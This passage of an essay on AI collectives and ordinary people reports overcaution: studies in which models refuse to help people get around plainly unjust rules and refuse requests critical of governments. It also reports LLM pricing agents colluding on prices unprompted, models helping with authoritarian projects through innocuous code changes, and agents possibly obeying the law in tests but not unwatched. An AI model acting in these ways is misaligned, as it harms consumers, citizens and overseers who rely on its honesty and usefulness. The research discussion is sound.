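Tomašev and colleagues also see an advantage in this arrangement, because regulators may find it easier to watch and slow down transactions between agents than to understand what goes on inside a single powerful system. But safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless the market rewards care. Enforcing the market's rules requires some central body, which powerful people or the patchwork itself might capture. Their proposal therefore brings back part of the danger of a singleton, though a body that only polices a market would have much less power than one that governs the world.

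### Whether AI agents fix prices

Several rivals protect customers only if they compete. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had AI agents set prices in simulated markets with a few sellers. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The risk of a price war seems to have been part of the reason. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions could change the prices a lot.

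The same kind of threat that could keep human review in place could also keep prices high. A seller that undercuts its rival gains customers today, but loses more later if the rival cuts its prices too. So collectives that are good at keeping promises to each other about safety may also be good at avoiding price competition.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how easily such collusion breaks down. Their agents ran mainly on DeepSeek-R1 and could see their own prices, sales and profits, but did not know how demand worked. The researchers made some agents patient, by telling them to maximise profit over a long period, and others short-sighted. They compared the resulting prices with the competitive level, at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price.

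| Sellers in the market | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model | 21% |
| One patient agent and one simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
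| Five patient agents | 3% |

Five sellers were enough to bring prices almost down to the competitive level, but three sellers charged even more than two did. A difference in model size hardly helped customers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. A rival running a different kind of program disrupted collusion much more, apparently because it could not interpret the agent's attempts to cooperate. If this holds more widely, customers gain more from rivals that work differently than from rivals that differ only in strength.

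These results favor having more rivals, whereas in the race example adding rivals made human review harder to keep. A world with five collectives might have fairer prices than a world with two, but also more accidents. No number of rivals is clearly best for ordinary people, which is one reason to want rules that let collectives cooperate on safety but not on prices.

How a company sets up its AI agents can also affect whether they compete on price. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues studied a market where sellers offer identical goods and every buyer chooses the cheapest (*How language model agents reshape price competition*, 2026). Older learning programs usually end up charging close to cost in such a market. AI agents competing with each other kept prices high when they set one price every round after seeing the full history, including their rival's prices. They moved towards competitive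 prices when they saw only a summary and chose a mix of prices for many rounds at a time. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an authority can't judge pricing agents by their instructions and underlying model alone.

Agents that can talk to each other may collude more openly. In a simulated auction described in the forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, models from every major developer repeatedly used an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices. Their only instruction was to maximise profit. This encourages collusion, so the result provides little evidence about agents that are also told to obey competition law. Keppo and colleagues found that their agents responded to explicit instructions to avoid colluding.

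All of these markets were artificial, but there is some evidence from real ones. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, which found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose when both stations in a local market had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. That software was simpler than today's AI agents. The argument of Evans and colleagues depends on collectives being strict in auditing each other's safety, but none of the experiments here tested whether they would be. Two auditors that inspect each other every year would have a similar temptation to cooperate, since each could gain from being lenient if the other was lenient in return.

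### When outsiders gain from rivalry

The resident described earlier gets her electricity, medicine and credit from one collective. If three collectives offered these services and she could easily switch, a quarrel with one of them would matter much less. She would be less dominated as well as better served, because none of the three could ruin her life by itself. But she must be able to take her savings and medical records with her, and the others must be free to accept her. If the three agreed to refuse each other's former customers, she would be as dependent on one collective as before.

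At least one of the three collectives must also want her. A collective will compete for her if she has money to spend, useful skills or a vote that affects its position. If machines do the work and she has no income, the right to leave does little to protect her, because no other collective gains by taking her in. Likewise, emigration, the first protection on Bostrom's list, helps only people whom another state will admit.

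Like a strike, rivalry between collectives helps outsiders most while the collectives still need them. A public payment that people could spend with any collective would give the collectives a reason to compete even for people without jobs, but someone would have to make the collectives fund it.

Being able to switch collectives also does little to protect people from harms that spread. A customer who leaves a careless collective still lives through the blackout it causes, and someone who leaves one side in a war may still be within range of the weapons. People can't choose between armed collectives as they choose between electricity suppliers, because each collective is likely to control its own territory. In another of Critch's stories, three automated organisations avoid a conflict by dividing the Earth between them. They remain rivals and keep fortifying their borders, but the people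 inside each territory can deal with only one of them.

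## How states and companies treated ordinary people in the past

People inside a fortified territory who can deal with only one organisation would be in much the same position as most people in history. Peasants usually lived under one state and had little chance of moving to another. How states and powerful companies treated them therefore partly tests the claim that institutions look after the people they need. Four cases are relevant: the first farming states, the East India Company in Bengal, British industrialisation, and the mass armies of the two world wars.

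### Early states that had to hold on to their subjects

The first small, walled states that collected taxes appeared in the valley of the Tigris and Euphrates around 3100 BCE, more than 4,000 years after people first settled and grew crops. The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Against the Grain* (2017) that many of these states' subjects would have been better off elsewhere.

His evidence includes skeletons, which show that people who depended on grain were smaller and worse nourished than hunter-gatherers, and that the women were more often anaemic, according to LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2017). Disease spread easily in crowded settlements, so farmers kept up their numbers only through very high birth rates. Grain suited rulers because it was the only crop that was easy to store, tax and distribute, although others can give more food for the same land or work, as Australian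 Book Review explains.

These states badly needed people, because land was worth little without someone to farm it. Scott thinks they captured people and held them in bondage, and that they especially prized captive women of childbearing age. If he is right, needing people was not enough to make these states treat them well. A ruler who is short of workers can pay them more or stop them from leaving, and stopping them may be cheaper if he has soldiers.

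Being needed helps people only if they can withhold what others need from them. After the Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, English labourers won higher wages even though Parliament tried to hold wages down. In much of eastern Europe, where labour was also scarce, landlords instead gradually bound peasants to the land.

Kings, priests and officials ran the early states. Farmers and slaves worked inside them and had no say, while herders and foragers outside could trade with them or be raided by them. No court or electorate corrected abuses, so people ran away. Scott, quoted in Reason's *Statist Just-So Stories*, writes that they fled taxes, conscription and epidemics, and that they may have experienced the end of a state "as an emancipation".

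Scott's argument has gaps, however. The skeletal evidence compares farmers with foragers, and farming is thousands of years older than the state, so kings and taxes can't explain most of the damage to health. Bones are also hard to interpret. Many illnesses mark a skeleton only if the person survives long enough, so damaged bones can come from a population that was better at surviving. In his review of *Against the Grain*, Guy Middleton (2019) notes that Scott claims no particular expertise in archaeology and takes his examples from Mesopotamia, Egypt and China. According to Wikipedia's article on the book, a review in *Science* called the thesis fascinating but "somewhat speculative".

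Early states may also have made daily life less violent, so people who escaped a state's taxes by fleeing may have lost its protection too. The economic historians Joerg Baten and Giacomo Benati and the archaeologist Arkadiusz Sołtysiak studied more than 3,500 skeletons from the ancient Middle East. Injuries from violence were most common between about 4500 and 3300 BCE, shortly before the first states, and then became rarer for more than a thousand years.

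### The company that taxed Bengal

The East India Company was a London trading company that resembled a modern firm. It had 24 directors, and its shareholders expected dividends, but it also had an army. In 1765, after this army defeated the region's rulers, the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. Some 20 to 30 million people lived there, and they had no say in what the Company did.

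The rains failed in 1769, and famine followed. According to the Environment & Society Portal, drought, bad harvests and British policy together killed as many as ten million people, a third of the population. The death toll is very uncertain. History Ireland's *Demographic crisis* calls the famine massive but poorly documented, and the historian Rajat Datta has argued that it killed somewhat more than a million people.

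The Company kept collecting taxes while people starved, though it had not caused the drought. It had controlled the taxes for only four years and still relied on local officials to collect them. In 1772 its governor in Bengal, Warren Hastings, told the directors that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, but that net tax receipts in 1771 had exceeded those of 1768. He wrote that the revenue had been "violently kept up". One method was a levy that made surviving villagers pay the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled. If 90 families owed 10 rupees each and 30 of them died, the other 60 would owe 15 rupees each.

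The East India Company needed Bengal's taxpayers, but it could lose many of them without losing income for a year or two. It raised its dividend to 12.5% in 1771. Revenue would fall later, when villages stood empty and nobody farmed the land. By then, many of the officials who had profited would have gone home to Britain with their fortunes.

Money troubles gave Parliament its opening. In 1772 the Company ran short of cash and asked the government for a loan. Borah, in *The Total History of the Bengal Famine of 1769-70*, argues that the famine led to the wider financial crisis of that year. Historians more often begin with the failure of a London bank, one of whose partners had speculated in Company shares. Over the following decades, Parliament took away the Company's independence step by step:

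| Date | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent the Company £1.4 million, created a governor-general with a council, and provided for a royal court in Calcutta |
| 1784 | Put the Company's political decisions under a board that answered to the government |
| 1788–1795 | Tried Hastings for misconduct and acquitted him |
| 1813 | Ended most of the Company's monopoly on trade with India |
| 1833 | Ended its remaining trade, so that it only governed |
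| 1858 | Transferred its territories to the Crown, after a rebellion that began among its Indian soldiers |

Parliament succeeded because it was stronger than the Company. The directors lived within reach of British courts, and the Company needed Parliament to renew its charter. A government could not discipline a company this way if the company had become more powerful than the government. Even in this case, Parliament had mixed motives. The Treasury had been receiving £400,000 a year from the Company since 1767, and many members of Parliament owned its shares.

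The reforms protected British interests more reliably than Indian ones, because the people of Bengal still had no vote. According to the Environment & Society Portal's *Government response*, Sir Richard Temple's relief effort kept deaths to few or none during the Bihar famine of 1874, but British officials criticised him. Relief was much stingier when another famine struck southern and western India in 1876, and more than five million people died. The economist Amartya Sen has pointed out that India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947. He credits elections and a free press, which make it politically risky for a government to let people starve.

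### The decades when British wages lagged

A less violent danger is that machines make a country richer while its workers gain very little. During Britain's industrialisation, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%, according to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009). Allen named this period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in 1845. From 1840 to 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

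Factory owners gained most during the pause. Allen estimates that capital's share of national income rose from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to more than 40% by the mid-nineteenth. Owners needed the workers in their new factories, but could easily replace any one who left.

People who competed with the machines from outside did much worse. The number of handloom weavers in Britain rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, because spinning machines had made yarn cheap and weaving was still done by hand. Power looms then replaced most of them, and by 1850 only 43,000 remained. Handloom weavers' weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, but was back at 75 by 1830. Automating one step of a job can make the people who do the next step more valuable until a machine can do that step too.

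Allen thinks wages recovered because investment caught up with technology. Machines, houses and towns were scarce at first, so the people who owned them took most of the gains and invested part of their profits. Suppose each worker needs one machine. If there are 100 workers and 80 machines, 20 people are looking for work and employers can keep wages low. Once there are 120 machines, 20 stand idle and employers must compete for workers. Allen's model is less rigid, but employers in it still find it hard to replace workers with capital.

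Other historians give more weight to particular events:

- The Napoleonic Wars and bad harvests made food expensive early in the century.
- The Corn Laws kept imported grain expensive until Parliament repealed them in 1846.
- Cheap American grain arrived in large quantities after 1870, so wages bought more food.
- Millions of people emigrated, which left fewer workers competing for jobs in Britain.

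Allen replies that his model reproduces the pause and the recovery without any of these events, though that does not prove they had little effect. Population growth matters more in his account. When he removes it from the model, wages rise almost as fast as output from the start. But population growth cannot be the whole explanation, because it was just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising. Votes and trade unions probably did little to start the recovery. Wages began to rise around 1840, but most working men in the towns could not vote until after 1867, and unions did not gain secure legal status until 1871.

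Economic historians also disagree about how large the pause was. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, compares several estimates, including wage figures by Charles Feinstein, by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, and by Gregory Clark:

| Estimate | Growth from 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts | 38% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
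| Real wages, Feinstein's pay figures with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

Clark's figures show no pause. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two highest wage estimates, but he still finds a smaller gap than Allen did. He also finds that labour's share of national income hardly changed, at 61% in 1770 and 60% in 1860. Profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% to 8.5%.

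Workers' living standards could lag even while they kept their share of income, because the goods they made, such as cotton cloth, became cheaper relative to the goods they bought, such as food. Crafts adds that the population was growing so fast that, under earlier economic conditions, real wages would have fallen by about a quarter by 1820. On his account, Britain's main problem was slow growth. Steam engines added almost nothing to productivity before 1830.

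Whichever estimates are right, the recovery after 1840 is only limited reassurance about AI. In the example, the owners of idle machines bid for workers because the machines could not run without them. Owners of AI agents that run themselves would have no such reason to bid for workers, however many agents they had. The recovery also came too late for many people, such as a weaver who was 30 when his pay peaked in 1805 and 65 by 1840.

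### What states gave in return for soldiers

States later needed ordinary people for a more dangerous job. Before railways, an army of millions would have starved, because soldiers could walk to a battle but their supplies could not. Armies mostly lived off the land they crossed. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, traced the armed forces of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. These are their averages for years of war:

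| Century | Armed forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Armies became larger after 1859, when railways first played a major part in a war, and smaller after about 1970, when precise long-range weapons reduced the need for large armies. The French Revolution made little difference to the overall pattern, although many scholars treat it as the start of mass warfare. Universal conscription also mostly came after the railways. Austria introduced it in 1868, Russia in 1874 and Britain in 1916.

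*War and Endogenous Democracy*, a 2008 paper, emphasises that conscripts are useful only if they are willing to fight. Governments therefore had a reason to offer them something, and one thing they offered was heavier taxes on the rich. According to *Taxation as Compensation* in the New Rambler Review, the top income tax rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920 in advanced economies that mobilised for the First World War, but only from 10% to 17% in those that did not.

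Scheve and Stasavage, in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, found the same pattern in inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000. Taxes rose after mass mobilisation for war, but there was little evidence that extending the vote raised them. This is a problem for Goldstein and Salib's hope that votes will protect people who are no longer needed, because if a wider vote alone did little to tax inherited wealth, it may do little to share out the profits of AI.

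Governments also offered the vote. In *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) estimated how likely a country where some men could not vote was to extend the vote to more of them in a given year. The chance was 11.9% for countries with conscription that were at war, 2.3% for countries with conscription in peacetime, and about 1.5% for countries without conscription. Britain, for example, gave the vote to all men in 1918, two years after it began to conscript them. It also gave the vote to many women over 30, largely because of their war work.

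Heavier taxation of the rich during mass wars is the clearest case of people winning something because a state needed them, but the evidence is mixed. The top tax rates of mobilising and other countries diverged much less in the Second World War than in the First, partly because countries outside the war also raised theirs sharply. According to *War mobilization or war destruction?*, countries whose factories and buildings were badly damaged held back from taxing the rich because they wanted the rich to rebuild. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, found that mass war led to heavier taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent them. A superhuman collective would probably give its owners plenty of such resources.

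The motive for taxing the rich is also in dispute. Scheve and Stasavage think people wanted the rich to make a fair sacrifice when the poor were risking their lives. Cato Institute's *Taxing the Rich* accepts that taxes rose with mass war but finds the evidence for that explanation weak. The desperate need for money could have had a similar effect.

Another possible explanation is that governments extended the vote because they feared revolution. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen studied European countries from 1820 to 1938 and found that governments extended the vote when revolutionary events in neighbouring countries made revolution at home seem more likely. They found only some evidence that war had the same effect. Ingesson and colleagues doubt that fear explains their own result, because conscription did not make a transition to democracy more likely just after a war, when returning armed men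 threaten a government most. Their evidence is also limited, because it includes only 47 extensions of the vote.

A state that needed people's service did not always treat them as members. More than a million Indians served overseas for Britain in the First World War, but they remained outside the political community that rewarded soldiers. The reforms of 1919 gave the vote to only a small minority of India's population.

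The decades after mass armies shrank give some idea of which gains last. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and its top income tax rate fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and cut its top rate from 83% to 40% between 1979 and 1988. Neither country took the vote away from the men it no longer conscripted, and social spending in rich countries has since grown as a share of their economies. These changes had many causes, but they suggest that a constitutional right can outlast the need that produced it more easily than a tax rate can.

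### What capable states gave people

Strong states have also given ordinary people some of their greatest benefits. Life expectancy at birth in England and Wales was about 40 years in 1841 and is now about 80. Large organisations brought about much of this increase by building sewers, supplying clean water and vaccinating children. Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century, and eradicating it required governments across the world to cooperate. The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980.

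Growth alone did not bring these benefits. In 1841, life expectancy was about 26 years in booming Liverpool, compared with 45 in mostly rural Surrey. The historian Simon Szreter credits much of the later improvement to town councils that borrowed money for waterworks and sewers, and he thinks the wider vote helped persuade them. The physician Thomas McKeown had earlier argued that better food explained most of the fall in deaths. Both probably mattered, but better food does little to explain the decline of cholera, which spread through drinking water.

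Literacy also improved. About two thirds of English grooms and half of brides could sign their names in 1840, and nearly all could by 1900. Some of this schooling served the state. According to Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), the economists Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue that governments that needed mass armies provided more public goods, took less from their people and tried to turn them into a single nation. But children who were taught to read so that they would become loyal soldiers could also read newspapers that criticised the government.

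States also made killings much rarer within their borders. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimated that England had more than 20 homicides a year per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages, and about one in the twentieth century. Medieval records are patchy, but errors in them can't easily explain such a large fall. However, the states that reduced killings at home also fought the two world wars.

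In China, a state capable of sending basic health care to remote villages and of taking away their grain did great good and great harm within a generation. Life expectancy rose from 35–40 years in 1949 to about 65 in 1980, one of the fastest increases ever recorded. But the government's policies also caused the famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed between 15 and 45 million people. Local officials reported harvests that did not exist, and no free press or opposition party could contradict them.

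### How far the comparison holds

Past organisations were slow. In the 1770s a letter from London to Calcutta took around six months, so the East India Company's directors could wait a year for an answer. This made it harder for the Company to coordinate its actions, but also for London to stop abuses. Faster communication would help a regulator as well as a collective, if the regulator could keep up. Parliament first seriously restrained the Company in 1773 and ended its rule 85 years later, in 1858, but a superhuman collective could change beyond recognition in much less time.

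Past organisations were also made up of people who could refuse orders. The Company lost its territories after its own soldiers rebelled. But the possibility of refusal didn't reliably protect ordinary people. Ingesson and colleagues found no sign that conscription makes coups less likely, although many people expect citizen soldiers to defend democracy. Conscripts helped stop a coup against Charles de Gaulle in the early 1960s, but Chile's army used conscripts in its coup of 1973. The officers in Seoul are therefore not typical. Losing human soldiers would still matter, because a ruler who can't be sure they will obey has a reason to avoid giving outrageous orders.

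People could often outlive a bad ruler. Within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, the Soviet government announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. Spain held free elections less than two years after Franco died in 1975. A death might never bring such a change to a collective whose decisions depend on AI agents, because copies of an agent can run for as long as someone maintains them. That could also make good policies last longer, but it would remove one of the few remedies for people who can't vote or leave.

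These states and companies all needed large numbers of people. Early kings needed farmers, the Company needed taxpayers, factories needed workers and armies needed recruits. History therefore shows how rulers treat people who are easy or hard to replace, but the largest gap in the record is how they treat a whole population they could do without. The closest cases are the citizens of oil-rich states and the handloom weavers, though the weavers' children could still work in factories.

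History may also be too gloomy a guide to the future. An early king who wanted a larger palace had to take grain from people who were already close to hunger, so being generous to them meant giving up a great deal. A collective made very rich by AI could support everyone while giving up far less.

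## Which conditions make close integration beneficial or dangerous

A collective made rich by AI could afford to look after everyone but might not choose to. Six conditions would leave ordinary people less dependent on its goodwill, and outsiders could check each condition without relying on the directors' word.

| Condition | Danger it blocks | How to tell whether it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Almost anyone can become a member | An elite gains abilities that everyone else lacks | Compare members with the whole population by income, region and age |
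| The collective still needs people's consent | Directors can ignore refusals because nothing stops when people refuse | Find out which work would halt within a month if people stopped cooperating |
| Members can really leave | Members put up with bad treatment because they can't manage alone | Count how many leave each year, and ask how they are living a year later |
| People can contest and reverse decisions | Mistakes and abuses become permanent | Re-examine a random sample of decisions, and time how long a correction takes |
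| Many people share control | A few people use the collective against the rest | Find the smallest group that could give a harmful order and have the agents carry it out |
| People have a claim on the gains | Machines take over the work and people lose their income | Compare what people receive with what the collective earns, and check who could stop the payments |

Meeting one condition doesn't make up for missing another. For example, a company could give everyone a free AI agent while three executives decided what all the agents do. Billions of people would then depend on those executives every day, which could be more dangerous than a collective with few members.

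An organisation chart is a poor guide to who controls a collective. A board of nine may need five votes to decide anything, but if one engineer can quietly change the agents' instructions, that engineer could misuse the collective alone.

Machines reduce the need for people's consent, but a legislature can restore some of that need. England's Parliament did this in 1689 with the Mutiny Act, which let officers punish deserters and mutineers by court martial. The act usually lasted only a year, so a king who wanted a standing army had to keep going back to Parliament. A modern version could make a collective's right to run its data centres expire every year unless an elected body renewed it. The threat to refuse renewal would be credible only if the legislature could stop part of the collective's work without cutting off everyone's electricity and medicine.

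A formal right of appeal may protect fewer people than it seems to. In 2023, the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans for older Americans fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to the health research organisation KFF. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of these refusals, and about 82% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so most of the other refusals may have been correct. But nearly three million refusals were not appealed, so even a small share of mistakes would affect many patients.

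### What broad participation has achieved

Community Notes, on the social network X, may be the largest working system in which ordinary users make a decision together. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. Software then publishes the notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. It does this by splitting each rating into parts:

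rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term accounts for ratings that people give because a note suits their side. Suppose 90 of 100 raters belong to one political camp and 10 to the other. Everyone in the larger camp and one person in the smaller camp like note A, while 54 people in the larger camp and six in the smaller camp like note B. A simple count favours A by 91 to 60. If both camps count equally, A gets (100% + 10%) / 2 = 55% and B gets 60%, so B wins. The real calculation is more complicated but has a similar effect.

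Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found in 2025 that reposts of a post fell by almost half after a note appeared on it. Over the post's whole life, the drop was only about 12%, because most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared. More than nine in ten proposed notes never appear, often because too few people from both sides agree on them.

The volunteers' ratings decide which notes appear on X, without a manager approving each one, but they decide nothing else. X's owner, Elon Musk, can change the formula or close the system. In February 2025 he complained that governments and the press were gaming it and promised to fix it.

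In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could help people agree on something harder than a factual note. Their "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, worked with small groups of people in Britain on divisive political questions:

1. Each person wrote down an opinion.
2. The system drafted several statements that might speak for the whole group.
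3. It predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and chose the winner of a simulated election.
4. People criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it.

More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. A trial with a representative sample of the British public gave similar results. But the system did not check facts, so a group could unite around a false claim, and no government had promised to act on the statements.

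A related exercise in early 2025 came closer to a real decision. Nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, cast more than a million votes on some 4,000 ideas for the area's future. AI software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted and summarised the results. Local officials wanted the results for a 25-year plan but did not commit to following them.

AI companies have also asked the public what rules their models should follow. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own. The researchers trained one small model on each list. The two models were about equally capable, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test. Anthropic still kept its own list, though it later added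 one principle from the exercise, on respecting the rights of disabled people, to the rules for its commercial models.

OpenAI ran a similar survey of about 1,000 people around the world in 2025, and changed some of its published rules where respondents disagreed with them. Both companies wrote the questions and decided which answers to adopt. A collective could consult people this way for years without giving them any control. The way to tell whether the public has control is to look for cases where it disagreed with the directors and got its way.

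### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

If AI agents replace the officers and officials who might refuse an illegal order, developers could train the agents to refuse it. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that agents in high-stakes work, especially in government, should be loyal to the people they serve only within the limits of the law. They call an agent without such limits an "AI henchman", which would obey the law only when breaking it might get the person it serves into trouble.

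A hypothetical case illustrates the danger. A prisoner will lose his sight unless he takes a medicine every day for a month. He insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine, and the prisoner goes blind. He can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, nobody owes him compensation, because the agent is not a "person" whom he can sue, the medical staff did not know that the note was false, and in some states the government is immune.

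O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents should follow the law rather than values their developers think are better, because elected legislatures make the law and courts can settle disputes about it, while developers are a tiny and unrepresentative group. When Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943, critics concluded that the company's staff had built their own politics into the product.

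The proposal drew mostly friendly criticism at a 2025 workshop of more than forty scholars. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants thought ordinary liability could restrain private companies. Few disputed that liability would restrain a government's AI agents less than it restrains human officials. Others worried that giving legal duties to an agent would distract from the company that built it.

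In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) thinks the legal side of the plan is realistic. Spanish law already lets people sue investment funds and similar bodies that hold their own assets but are not legal persons. If an AI agent held assets in the same way, the blinded prisoner could claim compensation from them.

She is much less confident about the technical side. Nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will follow the law, and an agent might obey it in tests but break it once people stop watching. It might also learn to satisfy the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. Training it to respect the purpose requires the kind of moral judgement that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped not to rely on.

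This is the most damaging objection, because a government that believed its agents would refuse illegal orders might feel safe dismissing the people who would have refused. Some evidence supports it. *The Dictatorship Eval* (Hall, March 2026) tested five leading models on 138 scenarios in which someone wanted help with authoritarian projects such as mass surveillance. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI resisted every direct request, xAI's Grok complied with about half, and DeepSeek's model complied with nearly 80%. Euphemistic wording raised compliance only slightly. But when the request was for an innocent-looking change to a program, all five models made it almost every time, even though the code plainly showed the program's authoritarian purpose. AI models scored the responses, and Hall had not yet checked the scores against human ratings.

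Hall later wrote in his newsletter, Free Systems, that Anthropic had begun using his test to train and evaluate its models, and that a newer model did better on it. A model trained on a test may learn the test's scenarios without learning to recognise similar ones, so he wants fresh scenarios that developers can't see.

Laws can also be unjust. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models to help people get around rules that a reasonable person would immediately see as indefensible, such as a housing policy that discriminated against families. The models refused 75.4% of the time, and often discussed what was wrong with the rule before refusing. The study used invented cases and left out legitimate routes such as filing a complaint, so ordinary users may get more help. The results still suggest that training models to respect rules can lead them to help enforce unjust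 ones.

This appears to cross borders. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* describes a test of how models respond to requests for material critical of governments. The board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, sent the requests from Australia. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries that punish such criticism and 14% of those about five that do not. According to Fortune (2026), the board could not determine why, but suggested that the models might have absorbed biases from their training data or that companies might be worried about liability.

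Declining to help someone break a bad law is different from enforcing it. Developers could teach agents to reject illegal orders from officials without teaching them to police ordinary people. The workshop's participants similarly noted that people dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits.

The law may also be unclear just when it matters most. On the night of Yoon's martial law, an AI agent would have had to judge within minutes whether his decree was legal, but South Korea's Constitutional Court did not rule on it until April 2025. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a suggestion that military agents could stay out of real constitutional crises. That would have kept the helicopters in Seoul on the ground. But if agents had also run the assembly's doors and voting system, staying out might have stopped the lawmakers from meeting.

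Some harmful acts are legal because no human could have done them on a large enough scale, and legislators can close these gaps in the law only after they notice them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives the example of sophisticated trading agents that might get around rules designed to stop people from manipulating financial markets.

### Outside evaluators inside laboratories

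Evaluators working inside an AI company could see things that outsiders can't, such as how the company trains its models, who may change the models' instructions and what its strongest unreleased model can do. They might find a hidden loyalty in a model before it went on sale, or notice that a few executives had reserved the best system for themselves. METR's reviews at Anthropic show part of what such evaluators can do, though Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could read.

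Evaluators also depend on the company for access and perhaps for pay, and they could lose both by writing a harsh report. Accountants have long had this problem. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for services other than auditing, and approved accounts that were badly misleading. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted which other services auditors could sell to their clients and created a public board to inspect auditors. AI evaluators would probably need similar protection, such as a public fund that pays them and a legal right of access that the company can't withdraw.

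Even an independent evaluator who approves a model in March may not know that someone changed its instructions in April. A few dozen people also can't follow tens of thousands of agents without using AI themselves, much as Evans and colleagues propose for institutions that audit one another. And an evaluator who finds something alarming can do little unless a regulator, a court or the public can act on the report.

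### Shared ownership of AI income

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for public and non-profit AI development and for sharing the economic benefits widely. A public fund could share them by owning part of every large AI company and paying each resident a dividend. Unlike wages, the dividend would not shrink if machines took over a resident's job.

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from a fund built on oil money since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. The payments are very popular, yet in 2016 the governor vetoed roughly half of the dividend, cutting it to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year because the dividend had to compete for money in the budget like other spending. If people had no income except such payments, whoever could cut them would have great power over those people.

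Private promises may be weaker still. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it replaced this cap with ordinary shares, of which the non-profit received about a quarter. That stake could be worth a lot, but the people who were supposed to benefit had no say in the exchange.

Voting shares would give people some control as well as income, unless they sold the shares. In the early 1990s, Russia gave nearly 150 million people vouchers for state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and managers and well-connected investors ended up with much of the control. A law could forbid people to sell their shares, but that could hurt someone who needs a lump sum now, for example to pay for an operation.

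National funds would also leave out most of the world. If nearly all the AI income goes to companies in the United States and China, people in Nigeria would have no more say over those companies than the people of Bengal had over the East India Company. They would have no claim on the income unless the two countries agreed to share it.

### Wide access to models

If everyone can use the strongest AI, an opposition party could check the government's claims with a system as good as the government's, and someone who left one collective could use similar tools elsewhere. Open-weight models give the most complete access, since nobody can take them back once people have downloaded them.

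Wide access also makes open-weight models dangerous. Suppose a model can help someone design a deadly virus, and one person in ten million would try. If 100 million people can use it, about ten will try. If only 10,000 people can, the expected number is 0.001, assuming the smaller group is no more malicious than the larger one. A model's built-in refusals don't help much once people have a copy, because users can retrain the model to remove them. Open-weight agents would undermine law-following AI for the same reason, since anyone could retrain one to obey illegal orders.

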